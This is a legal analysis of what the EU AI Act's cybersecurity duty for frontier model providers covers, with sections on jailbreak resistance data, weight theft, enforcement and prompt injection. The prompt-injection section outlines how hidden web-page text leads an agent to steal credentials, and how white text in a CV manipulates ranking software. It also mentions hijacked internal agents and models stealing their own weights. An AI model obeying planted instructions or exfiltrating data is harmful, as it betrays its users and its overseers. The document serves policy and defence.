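The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found vulnerabilities in every system the institute had tested, but also large improvements. For certain kinds of malicious request, the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed by a factor of 40. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) reported that the time needed to find a "universal" jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours.

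In his talk that month, Davies gave the times as ten minutes and seven hours. He also showed that getting a single model to help with biological misuse took about five hours, while getting it to help with other categories of harm took about ten minutes. This uneven protection probably reflects where the provider had put its effort, which makes sense if the aim is to reduce systemic risk.

More capable models weren't much harder to jailbreak. Capability benchmark scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies attributed the progress to effort and investment, including separate classifiers and extra training. This matters legally because a duty to protect against jailbreaks, whichever part of Article 55 it falls under, can make a difference only if providers are able to make their models more resistant.

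In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that could produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. By the summer, some newer models were more resistant to jailbreaks. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the test, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. Attacks succeeded against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The estimated costs differed between models by a factor of more than 100, which would put the cheapest jailbreak at less than about $140.

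The two organisations measured different things, so their numbers don't form a single trend. FAR.AI's result shows only that the two strongest models withstood the attacks it ran. Still, a hundredfold difference between models on sale at the same time makes it hard for a provider at the bottom of that range to argue that current technology allows nothing better.

### What the wide reading would demand

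Even if any safeguard can be circumvented with enough effort, the wide reading wouldn't put every provider in breach, because Article 55 only requires adequate protection. But it would require the Commission to decide which attackers a model's refusals should be able to resist.

The Code requires signatories to protect model weights against, among others, groups comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Ten people working full time for three months put in about 4,800 hours, nearly 700 times the seven hours that Davies reported for a much-improved model. FAR.AI's $14,000 is a lower limit, so it can't be used to work out what €1 million would buy, but it is far too small to reassure a provider much.

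If the Commission applied that standard to jailbreaks, many providers would probably have to restrict their most capable models to vetted users. That may be the right policy for some models, but it would be a very large requirement to infer from the word "cybersecurity", and the legislators gave the Commission a more direct way to impose it through the risk-mitigation duty.

A supporter of the wide reading could set a lower standard for jailbreaks than for theft. Refusals might only have to withstand an amateur working for a few evenings, with much stronger protection for requests about pathogens than for requests for insults. That would be sensible, but it is close to what the Code already requires of safety mitigations. They must be sufficiently robust, and Appendix 3.2 requires evaluators to be at least as capable as the people likely to misuse the model in the scenario at issue. The main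 effect of this version of the wide reading would be that the same work also counted as cybersecurity protection.

Some computer security methods can also be applied to jailbreaks. Security teams have long used severity scores to decide which software flaws to fix first, and in July 2026 Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites. The Code also borrows from security practice. Under Measure 3.5, providers can't retaliate against outside evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. But these rules belong to the Code's provisions on monitoring systemic risk. A provider can handle jailbreaks as it handles software flaws without point (d) requiring it to make its model resistant to them.

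The choice of reading would also affect reporting. On the wide reading, a universal jailbreak could trigger the Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches before anyone had used it to cause harm. The AI Office might welcome the early warning, but testers find jailbreaks so often that the Office could receive many reports about weaknesses that providers had already fixed. Measure 7.6 of the Code is more selective. It requires a signatory to update its report on a model if a jailbreak materially undermines the signatory's reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. The AI Office must get access to the updated report within five business days of its approval.

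## Telling cybersecurity apart from robustness and misuse prevention

Attacks other than jailbreaks could also fall under either the cybersecurity duty or the risk-mitigation duty. For example, a criminal can log in with a customer's stolen password, plant instructions in a web page that someone's AI agent will read, or get a model's help with a crime simply by asking.

Engineers would describe these attacks with three overlapping terms. Cybersecurity protects systems and data. Adversarial robustness is how well a model and its safeguards withstand inputs designed to make them fail. Misuse prevention is the broader job of keeping people from using a model to do harm, whether or not they have to trick it. Of the three, Article 55 mentions only cybersecurity, so providers and regulators need a way to tell what that term covers.

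### Four possible tests

Laws and technical writers already use something like each of these tests:

- Asset: did someone attack or expose the model or its infrastructure? Article 55(1)(d) takes this approach, since it requires protection "for" those two things.
- Authorisation: did someone go beyond the access that the provider gave them? Commitment 6 of the Code covers "unauthorised" releases and access, and Article 15(5) refers to "unauthorised third parties".
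- Means: did someone exploit a technical flaw, or only use the service as offered? Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards agency NIST, cover attacks that exploit "the statistical, data-based nature of ML systems".
- Harm: did control over the model pass to someone else? *Regulating AI Agents* draws a similar line between criminals who run their own agents and criminals who hijack other people's.

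Intention might seem like a fifth test. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) assigns accidents to safety and deliberate attacks to security, and illustrates the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number calculated from the text, lets the recipient notice if noise has garbled the message. It doesn't help against someone who changes the message on purpose, because they can calculate a new checksum to match. Detecting deliberate changes requires a code that depends on a secret key.

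Knowing whether a threat is deliberate helps in choosing defences, but intent cannot define cybersecurity under Article 55, because the article covers accidental leaks too. Intent also does not distinguish misuse from theft, since both are deliberate.

### The tests on ten cases

In this table, "yes" means that the test would make the event a cybersecurity matter for the model's provider.

| Event | Asset | Authorisation | Means | Harm |
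|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the weights with an engineer's login | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |
| An engineer leaves the weights in a public folder | Yes | No | No | Yes, once someone downloads them |
| Attackers flood the servers with traffic | Yes | Doubtful | No | No |
| A user gets a pathogen protocol through role-play | No | No | Arguably | No |
| A permitted user asks for help with a cyberattack and gets it | No | No | No | No |
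| A user evades an identity check to reach a restricted model | Doubtful | Yes | Depends on how | No |
| A criminal uses a customer's stolen password | Usually not | Yes | Not necessarily | No |
| A web page hijacks a customer's agent | No | Yes | Yes | Only over that agent |
| A customer removes refusals through a paid fine-tuning service | No | No | Arguably | Only over a private version |
| A stranger removes refusals from published weights | No | No | No | No, he already had control |

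The top three events are easy cases, because Recital 115 covers theft, leaks and cyberattacks. Only the asset test classifies all three correctly. The means test can miss the theft, since the thief may have typed in a valid password. The authorisation test misses the leak, because the engineer was allowed to handle the file and the stranger who downloads it bypasses no barrier. The harm test misses the flood of traffic, which stops customers from using the model but doesn't give the attackers control of it.

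### Permitted users and identity checks

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group, most likely sponsored by the Chinese state, had used agents based on Claude for cyber-espionage. Such cases fall under point (b), because the Code treats cyber offence as a systemic risk. The cybersecurity duty does not cover them because it concerns the security of the model itself, and this group used the model to attack other people's systems.

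The authorisation test works only if it refers to what an account can technically reach. As with distillation, the terms of use can't determine the provider's obligations, so a supporter of the test couldn't save it by replying that the terms forbid hacking and the group therefore exceeded its permission.

The case falls under point (b), but it is still hard to prevent. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that filters and refusals work best against a single harmful request and much less well when harm emerges from a long series of actions. An agent might list the computers on a network, check which ones run outdated software and write a script to log in to them. System administrators routinely do all of this. The provider may have to review an account's behaviour over weeks to notice that something is wrong.

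Evading an identity check is harder to classify. Suppose a provider offers only vetted laboratories a version of its model that refuses fewer biology requests. One person gets an account by forging a letter from a university, and another finds a bug in the login page that lets him skip the vetting. Both end up using the restricted version.

The man with the bug has gained unauthorised access in the full sense, and the cybersecurity duty probably applies for the same reasons as in the Mythos case, where outsiders used a model that the public couldn't buy. The forger is harder to place because the provider did give him access, although it thought he was someone else. The vetting failed, and the Code lists limiting access to vetted users as a safety mitigation, so his case fits better under point (b). The two cases differ only slightly, and a sensible provider would guard against both without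 worrying much about which duty it was fulfilling.

A teenager who enters a false date of birth to use an ordinary chatbot also evades an identity check, but this has little to do with either duty because he only gains access to a model that any adult can use.

### Stolen accounts

The authorisation test treats all stolen passwords alike, but what matters under Article 55 is what the password opens.

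A thief with a hospital's API key can send requests at the hospital's expense. If he also has the password to its account, he may be able to read stored conversations about patients. That is a serious security breach, and data protection law covers it, but it leaves the model unchanged.

The answer changes if the hospital has fine-tuned its own version of the model and the thief can retrain or delete it. The glossary of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* includes those "fine-tuned for different purposes" among the versions of a model. A thief who retrains or deletes the hospital's version has therefore tampered with the model, at least under the Code, although damage to one customer's version will rarely amount to a systemic risk.

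An account at a vetted laboratory is more sensitive because it gives access to a version of the model that the provider has withheld from the public. Protecting such accounts arguably falls under both duties.

The Code's account controls mainly cover the provider's own staff and network. Appendix 4.3 mentions "compromised accounts", but only for people with access to unreleased weights, and neither it nor Appendix 4.1 mentions customers' accounts. Offering customers multi-factor authentication is still good practice, and a provider that didn't require it for accounts with access to a restricted model would need to explain why.

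### Prompt injection

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any web pages or emails it reads as one stream of text. Prompt injection works because the model cannot reliably tell which parts of that text are instructions and which are only material to work on. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form field, such as the one for a name, and the database runs it.

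The attack on a customer's agent goes roughly like this:

1. The attacker hides an instruction in a web page, for example in white text on a white background.
2. The customer asks the agent to do something harmless that involves reading the page.
3. The agent takes the hidden text for an instruction and follows it, using the passwords and tools that the customer gave it.

In November 2025, the security firm PromptArmor documented a case involving Google's agent Antigravity. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, instructions hidden in a website got the agent to steal a user's credentials and code and send them out.

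Prompt injection looks much more like ordinary hacking than jailbreaking does, because the user is the victim rather than the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues list these attacks under availability, integrity and privacy. A planted instruction could make an agent waste time on a pointless task (availability), put a false claim in a summary (integrity) or send someone's inbox to a stranger (privacy). Few security professionals would hesitate to call any of these a cybersecurity problem.

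It is a problem for the customer's cybersecurity, though, whereas Article 55(1)(d) protects the model. The weights stay secret and unchanged, so the next customer gets the same model. The exception is an agent inside the AI company that can reach the weights. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that such an agent, once hijacked, could act as a trusted insider and steal models and code.

The best argument for a wider duty is that the weakness lies in the model itself, so every application built on the model inherits it, and only the provider can train the model to resist planted instructions. This is a good reason for the provider to act, but it doesn't show that point (d) requires it to. If one planted instruction could make millions of agents act against their users, the weakness would plausibly be a systemic risk, and point (b) would require the provider to reduce it. Some of the best defences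 are also controlled by the company that builds the agent, which decides whether the agent can send files to strangers and whether it has to ask the user first.

### Fine-tuning and published weights

Vassilev and colleagues treat harmful fine-tuning as the same kind of attack whether it is done through a public interface or on published weights, because the attacker can change the model's parameters either way. This grouping makes technical sense.

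A provider that offers fine-tuning as a service can screen the examples that customers have to upload. Because it runs the fine-tuned model on its own machines, it can also test the model and delete it. A provider that has published its weights can't do any of this when someone fine-tunes a downloaded copy.

Neither case is a cybersecurity failure under the asset test, because the version everyone else uses stays the same. The Code supports this conclusion by covering fine-tuning attacks under safety mitigations. The glossary's broad definition of a model complicates it, because if a customer's version counts as a version of the model, he has altered the model by making it. But he paid for a private version that he could alter, unlike the thief who retrains the hospital's version without permission.

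The cybersecurity duty would apply if a flaw in the service itself let a customer overwrite the standard model with his own version or download the weights of either.

### The model and the applications built on it

Article 55 sets obligations for model providers, but many attacks target applications that other companies have built on the models. The AI Act classifies these applications as AI systems and regulates them separately.

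Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications with the help of a frontier model. An applicant adds a line in white text to his CV instructing the software to rank him first, and it does. The software is a high-risk system, so Article 15 requires it to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its output. The applicant was allowed to submit a CV, but nobody authorised him to alter the ranking. "Unauthorised" therefore refers here to altering the output, whereas in Commitment 6 it refers to releasing or getting access to the model.

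The duty to prevent this falls on the company that sells the ranking software. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) has a checklist for developers of such systems, which includes asking which thresholds show an appropriate level of cybersecurity and whether their security measures affect the Act's other requirements. Nobody can answer these questions by looking at the model alone, because the answers depend on what the software does with a CV and who checks the ranking.

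Leaving the attack to Article 15 has drawbacks. The rules for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Their content is also uncertain. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) found that robustness under Article 15 isn't defined precisely enough, despite continuing work on standards.

Many agents aren't high-risk systems, so Article 15 doesn't apply if, for example, a planted instruction makes a shopping assistant buy things its user didn't want. The Cyber Resilience Act may apply if the assistant is an app that people install, since that law covers digital products. The remaining gaps concern applications, and a duty to protect the model is poorly suited to filling them.

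The model's provider still has some responsibility for what happens in applications built on the model, and signatories of the Code have to consider those applications when they assess risks. Article 53 also requires providers to give the companies that build on their models a good understanding of what the models can and can't do. *Regulating AI Agents* considers this duty underspecified, because a provider could comply by giving only a few general caveats. It would be much more useful to tell those companies how often planted instructions succeeded in the provider's own tests.

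Often one company provides both the model and the product built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. An attack on ChatGPT's login page, its memory of past conversations or its filters may therefore involve several laws at once, and the company can't shift responsibility to another provider. The Code partly reflects this by requiring signatories that build their own model into a product to monitor the model there too.

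### What technical writers call security

Engineers often include more under "security" than the asset test does. Vassilev and colleagues list three traditional aims of attackers, which are to disrupt a system, corrupt it or extract its secrets. They add a fourth, misuse enablement, which they consider especially relevant to generative AI and define as deliberately circumventing the owner's technical restrictions on a system's use. Jailbreaks and harmful fine-tuning are both examples of misuse enablement.

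The extra category can support either side. It shows that security specialists now study jailbreaks as attacks, but it also suggests that jailbreaks didn't fit well under the traditional aims, which are close to the properties that EU cybersecurity law protects. Even this broad taxonomy leaves out the permitted user who gets help with a cyberattack just by asking, because that user hasn't circumvented anything. It also excludes accidents, so it would be a poor guide to a duty that covers accidental leaks. According to a footnote, the taxonomy sets no legal standard.

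The British government has a voluntary code on the cyber security of AI. *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (Sotiropoulos) lists evasion, prompt injection and model theft among the threats. Evasion means changing an input so that the system makes a mistake, as when a fraudster adjusts a payment so that a fraud detector misses it. The guide puts misuse "out of scope", but says that some of its controls, such as rate limits and logging, can also reduce misuse.

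The guide doesn't settle the role-play case. It defines prompt injection as exploiting a vulnerability with prompts that produce "unintended or harmful outputs", which fits the role-play. But getting a pathogen protocol out of a chatbot is also misuse, which the guide excludes. The British code is to form the basis of a specification from ETSI, a European standards body, so the same ambiguity could carry over into European practice.

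Researchers who set out to separate safety from security don't agree on the boundary either. Lin and colleagues treat building a filter as safety work but defending it as security work. They list content filters and training on human feedback among the tools of safety, and they give an attacker who forces a model past its safety filters as a prime example of a security problem.

They also quote the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, which separates safety from security differently. Its definition of safety includes preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes", and it defines security as resilience to "technical interference", such as cyberattacks and leaks. Yoshua Bengio, who led that report, also chaired one of the working groups behind the Code, which may help explain why the Code treats jailbreaks as a safety matter.

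Cisco (2025), which sells security products, described "security" and "safety" as inconsistently defined. Its own framework defines security as protecting AI systems from threats and safety as keeping their behaviour in line with human values, and the role-play fits both definitions.

These disagreements are mostly harmless, because the texts serve different purposes. A taxonomy for engineers should group attacks that call for similar defences. Article 55 has to specify what a company must protect, so a technical label is at most modest evidence of what the article means.

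### What depends on the label

For a provider that follows the Code, calling something a safety or a security matter has practical consequences:

| | Safety mitigations | Security mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Model weaker than an open one | Still required | Exempt |
| After the weights are public | Still required | No longer required |
| Measures in the Code | Examples to choose from | Required, unless an alternative achieves the same aim |
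| Testing | Model evaluations, normally including independent outside evaluators | Red-teaming and outside security reviews, as appropriate |
| Maximum fine under the Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same |

Suppose a closed model is slightly weaker than the best open one, and customers are using the provider's fine-tuning service to remove its refusals. Commitment 6 wouldn't cover this as a security matter, because the model is exempt, but Commitment 5 covers it as a safety matter and has no such exemption. Under the Code, people who want strict rules against misuse therefore have a reason to avoid the security label.

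Safety and security mitigations also require different evidence. For its safety mitigations, a signatory tells the AI Office what they are, how they meet the Code's standard and where they fall short. It must support this with evaluations that include attacks on the safeguards. For its security mitigations, it names the attackers it means to stop, explains how it would stop them and justifies any departure from the Code's list of measures. A good red-team report on a provider's network shows very little about how well its model resists jailbreaks, and vice versa.

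Record-keeping is slightly stricter for safety mitigations than for security mitigations. Under Measure 10.1, signatories keep a detailed description of their safety mitigations for at least ten years after the model's release. The measure's list of required documents doesn't include a description of security mitigations, though signatories must be able to show the AI Office how they mitigated risks generally.

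The distinction between cybersecurity and misuse matters less for incident reports. The Code's five-day reporting deadline applies when a model's involvement led to a serious cybersecurity breach, including one at another organisation. If a permitted user breaks into a power company with a model's help, the provider may have to report a cybersecurity breach even though its own security did not fail.

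### Which test fits the Act

The asset test fits Article 55 best, because it follows the article's wording and handles theft, leaks and floods of traffic correctly. A provider can apply it by asking whether the event left the model altered, exposed or unavailable for anyone other than the person who caused it. An intruder who switches off a filter for all customers meets this test, but a user who uses a prompt to get around one refusal does not, because the model is unchanged for everyone else. Poisoned training data also meets the test, even if the attacker never touched the provider's systems.

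The test's result depends on what counts as the asset. Lin and colleagues include "the critical functions the AI performs" among the assets that security protects. If refusing dangerous requests is one of those functions, every jailbreak is an attack on the asset. The reasons against counting refusal this way come from the rest of Article 55, especially point (b), not from the test. The test also doesn't determine whether a separate filter, a customer's private version or a model's hidden reasoning is part of "the model".

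Restricted models are the other difficult case. Someone who gets past the controls and uses such a model doesn't alter it, copy it or keep anyone else from using it, and whether they have "exposed" it depends on how that word is defined. Recital 115 mentions unauthorised access, so the authorisation test is needed here. It works reasonably well when the intruder has broken through a technical barrier. It works less well when someone gained access with a forged letter, and neither the Act nor the Code specifies how much deception makes permitted access unauthorised.

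## What makes protection adequate and what a breach proves

Whether a threat falls within the cybersecurity duty is a separate question from whether the provider met that duty. Model theft is plainly covered, but a provider can comply with the law and still have its weights stolen, or break it even if nothing is stolen. Judging compliance requires knowing what "adequate" means and what a successful attack proves.

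### A required level, not a guarantee

Lawyers distinguish obligations of result from obligations of conduct. A courier who promises to deliver a parcel owes a result and has failed if it never arrives, whereas a doctor owes careful treatment and hasn't necessarily failed if the patient dies.

Article 55(1)(d) has elements of both. The word "ensure" suggests a result, but the provider has to ensure an adequate level of protection, not that nobody ever steals the model. A provider that buys an excellent alarm system but never switches it on has not reached that level, whatever its intentions and even if nobody attempts a theft. If an exceptional attacker gets through strong defences, that alone doesn't make the protection inadequate.

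The rules on fines fit this reading. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent infringement, so it cannot fine a provider that took all reasonable care.

The Act doesn't list the factors that make protection adequate. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* ties security to the size of the systemic risk, and signatories accept that appropriate measures will often have to be at least "state of the art". The Code's glossary defines that term as going beyond best practice, so a signatory can't always defend its security by showing that its competitors do the same. Small companies may write less detailed reports, but Commitment 6 doesn't allow them weaker security. This makes sense, because a stolen model is equally dangerous whatever the size of the company that made it.

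Defences that were adequate at release may no longer be adequate a year later. Signatories have to reassess their safety framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if their mitigations are likely to become materially less effective. For their most capable models on the market, they normally update their report to the AI Office every six months.

### The Bulgarian tax agency

No court has yet interpreted "adequate" in Article 55, but the Court of Justice has dealt with a similar question in data protection law. In 2019, hackers got into the systems of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency, and the personal data of more than six million people appeared online. One of them, VB, sued the agency for about €510 over the fear that someone would misuse the data. Bulgaria's supreme administrative court referred the action for damages to the Court of Justice (eucrim, *Case C-340/21*).

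The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, requires "a level of security appropriate to the risk". In December 2023, the Court ruled that:

- Unauthorised access by outsiders does not, by itself, prove that the security measures were inappropriate.
- National courts must examine the actual measures, first identifying the risks and then asking whether the measures suited them.
- The organisation holding the data has to prove that its measures were appropriate.
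- An expert report is not always necessary as proof, and not always sufficient.

The Court reasoned that the GDPR is meant to manage the risk of a breach, not to eliminate it. It also reasoned that if every successful attack proved that an organisation's protection was inadequate, the organisation would have no chance to show that it had complied.

The first ruling carries over to Article 55 quite well, because an "adequate level" of protection is very similar to an "appropriate" level of security. The burden of proof is harder to transfer, because the GDPR expressly requires organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance and Article 55(1)(d) does not. Article 55(2) partly fills this gap by requiring a provider that relies on neither a code nor a standard to demonstrate that its own approach is adequate. Signatories make a similar commitment when they agree to explain their security to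 the AI Office.

VB was also claiming damages, whereas under the AI Act the Commission would impose a fine. The Commission has to prove the infringement in EU competition cases, and the same would probably apply here. A provider that can't explain how it protected its weights gives the Commission good evidence, but the provider isn't presumed to have broken the Act.

The Court refused to treat the breach of the Bulgarian tax records as proof of inadequate protection, even though nobody could recall the records. That nobody can recall stolen weights is therefore a weak reason to think data protection law is too lenient a model. A better reason is the scale of the possible harm, since a stolen frontier model could help someone attack people who have never had anything to do with the provider, and a fine afterwards wouldn't protect them. This is a good reason to require much stronger protection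 beforehand, but it doesn't make a theft better evidence that the protection was too weak.

### The attacker that providers must plan for

Whether protection is adequate depends on the attacker. Under Measure 6.1 of the Code, each signatory therefore sets a Security Goal, which names the attackers its security should stop. The goal must cover insiders and "non-state external threats", meaning groups comparable to ten cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million. According to the glossary, these groups already have major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the provider.

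Such a group is a serious opponent. If each member costs €10,000 a month, six months of work costs €600,000, which leaves €400,000 for, for example, a software flaw unknown to the software's maker. The group already has servers and hacking tools, so it doesn't have to buy them out of the budget. It could also bribe a technician, since the definition rules out access only at the start.

The definition closely follows the third of five attacker classes in the RAND report on securing model weights. The strongest class has about a thousand people, several years and up to $1 billion.

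AI agents may make the definition inconsistent. If €1 million worth of agents can do the work of fifty experts, the budget allows for a much stronger attacker than the headcount does. The Code doesn't address this directly, but signatories must take their models' current and expected capabilities into account when they set the goal. A provider whose own model is very good at hacking should probably assume that thieves have a similar one.

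The Security Goal must also cover "other expected threat actors". The Code doesn't name foreign intelligence services, but they are the obvious candidates because the outside attacker it defines is "non-state". Each signatory decides which attackers it expects, but a company with one of the world's most capable models could hardly claim that no government would want to steal it. If the company left governments out, it might meet its own goal and still breach Article 55, because following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

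A provider whose security goal includes protection against governments has a harder task than one whose goal doesn't. If the Commission judged each provider only by its own goal, the more ambitious one would be more likely to fail. The Commission should therefore judge each provider by the level of protection its model needed, and treat the goal as evidence of what the provider knew about the threat.

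### The same theft by criminals and by a state

Suppose attackers get into a provider's network through a flaw in its remote-access software. The supplier released a fix five months earlier, but the provider never installed it. The attackers find a forgotten backup of the weights and copy it over several weeks without setting off an alert.

If a ten-person criminal group did this, there is a strong case that the provider's protection was inadequate. Its Security Goal had to cover such a group, and the provider failed at three measures that Appendix 4 lists: regular updates, a registry of all copies and alerts for copying.

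If a state intelligence service did exactly the same, the legal result should hardly change. The provider can't excuse itself by saying that no company can keep out a determined government, because much weaker attackers could have used the same route.

The answer changes if the service used abilities that only a state is likely to have. It might have spent three years placing a tampered chip in the provider's servers and recruiting two engineers. If the provider had installed its updates, tracked every copy of the model and tested its alarms, this theft would be very little evidence of whether it could have stopped the criminals. The Commission would have to decide whether adequate protection for this model included defences against such an operation. It probably would not for a model slightly above the computing threshold, but it might for the most capable model in the world.

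The criminals could also get past good defences, for example by buying details of a previously unknown flaw. The theft would count against the provider, because its security goal included stopping them, but it wouldn't be conclusive. The provider could still show that independent testers had repeatedly failed to get in, or that its staff had noticed the intrusion within hours.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the thief's strength matters while the route is still unknown. It assumes that one provider in ten has inadequate defences and that thieves are equally likely to attack any provider.

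| Thief | Chance of success against adequate defences | Chance of success against inadequate defences | Chance that a victim's defences were inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-person group | 5% | 60% | 57% |
| State intelligence service | 50% | 90% | 17% |

For the ten-person group, the last figure is (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 57%. A theft by the group therefore raises the chance that the defences were inadequate from 10% to 57%. That is a good reason to investigate, but far from proof. A theft by the intelligence service raises the chance only to 17%.

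It can take months to identify a thief, and some are never identified. An investigator can often establish the thief's route sooner, and the route is usually better evidence than the thief's identity.

The absence of a known theft proves even less. Perhaps nobody tried, or perhaps a thief succeeded and the provider never noticed.

### Testing the defences

Appendix 4.5 of the Code is meant to provide better evidence of whether protection is adequate than waiting for a theft. It calls for red-teaming, bug bounties, integrity tests for staff, a secure way for outsiders to report problems, and intrusion detection on all networks and devices. Without intrusion detection, a provider can't credibly say that nobody has taken its weights.

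Independent security reviews are required only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the provider judges whether its own expertise is adequate. This is a weakness because a company with poor security may also fail to notice it. Any available reports from these reviews go to the AI Office and are useful evidence. But for the same reasons as in the Bulgarian case, a favourable report shouldn't settle whether protection is adequate. The reviewers may have tested the main weight store and never learned about the forgotten backup.

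The public sees much less of this evidence. Signatories publish only summaries, where these are needed to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and may remove anything that would weaken their security. This is reasonable, because a detailed description of the defences would help thieves, but outsiders must therefore depend on the AI Office to check the defences.

### The five-day deadline

Signatories to the Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware that their model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. If a provider discovers on 1 March that someone has copied its weights, the initial report is due by 6 March. The provider must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

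The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the provider's response, as far as the provider knows them. The analysis of root causes, including any failed safeguards, can come later. This is sensible because a provider may know within five days that its weights were stolen, but not how.

The Code is better read as requiring signatories to report the theft of a model's weights within five days, even if nobody has yet misused the stolen model. It names the exfiltration of weights as an example of a serious breach, and a five-day deadline would have little point if the provider could wait until someone misused the model. A provider could still argue that it has nothing to report before then, because the deadline appears in a commitment on "serious incidents" and the Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions. Under the Act, a theft becomes a serious incident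 only when it leads to one of the listed harms. This argument is stronger for providers outside the Code, who have only the Act's definition to go by.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, described supervision before August as very cooperative.

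Executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to make sure the companies had good cybersecurity and physical protection for their models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that she said the main question was how they prevent humans or AI from stealing the model. The security questions went only to some developers of the most advanced models, whom she didn't name, while more than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

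Her statement fits the view that the cybersecurity duty is mainly about theft, whether by a person or by the model itself. It also suggests that the Commission is looking at what providers do to prevent theft, not only at whether a theft has occurred. But a politician's summary in an interview isn't a legal interpretation, and it doesn't show that the Commission would exclude other threats.

Providers have to answer formal requests, and Stan reports that refusing one can itself lead to a fine. According to Euractiv, the Commission can first send a second request if a provider does not answer. It can also evaluate models, require specific measures and restrict a model's availability.

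The AI Office can evaluate a model by requesting access through an API or other technical means, including to source code. This works well for checking whether the model gives out pathogen protocols, but it reveals little about who can access the stored weights. For the cybersecurity duty, the Commission will therefore depend heavily on documents and on what providers tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders that made a similar complaint about the rules for frontier models in general. Its signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argued that the strictest obligations rest on companies' own declarations and that the EU needs the capacity to verify them.

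The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. When setting the amount, the Commission must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted and any commitments the provider has made under a code.

The Commission has come closest to using these powers over the summer's agent incidents. According to Uuk, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their security and safety practices. In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently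 assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

As of 6 December 2026, there was no known decision on what Article 55(1)(d) requires, and the first proceedings may not produce one. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That would be a case under point (b), which the Commission could decide without explaining what makes cybersecurity protection adequate.
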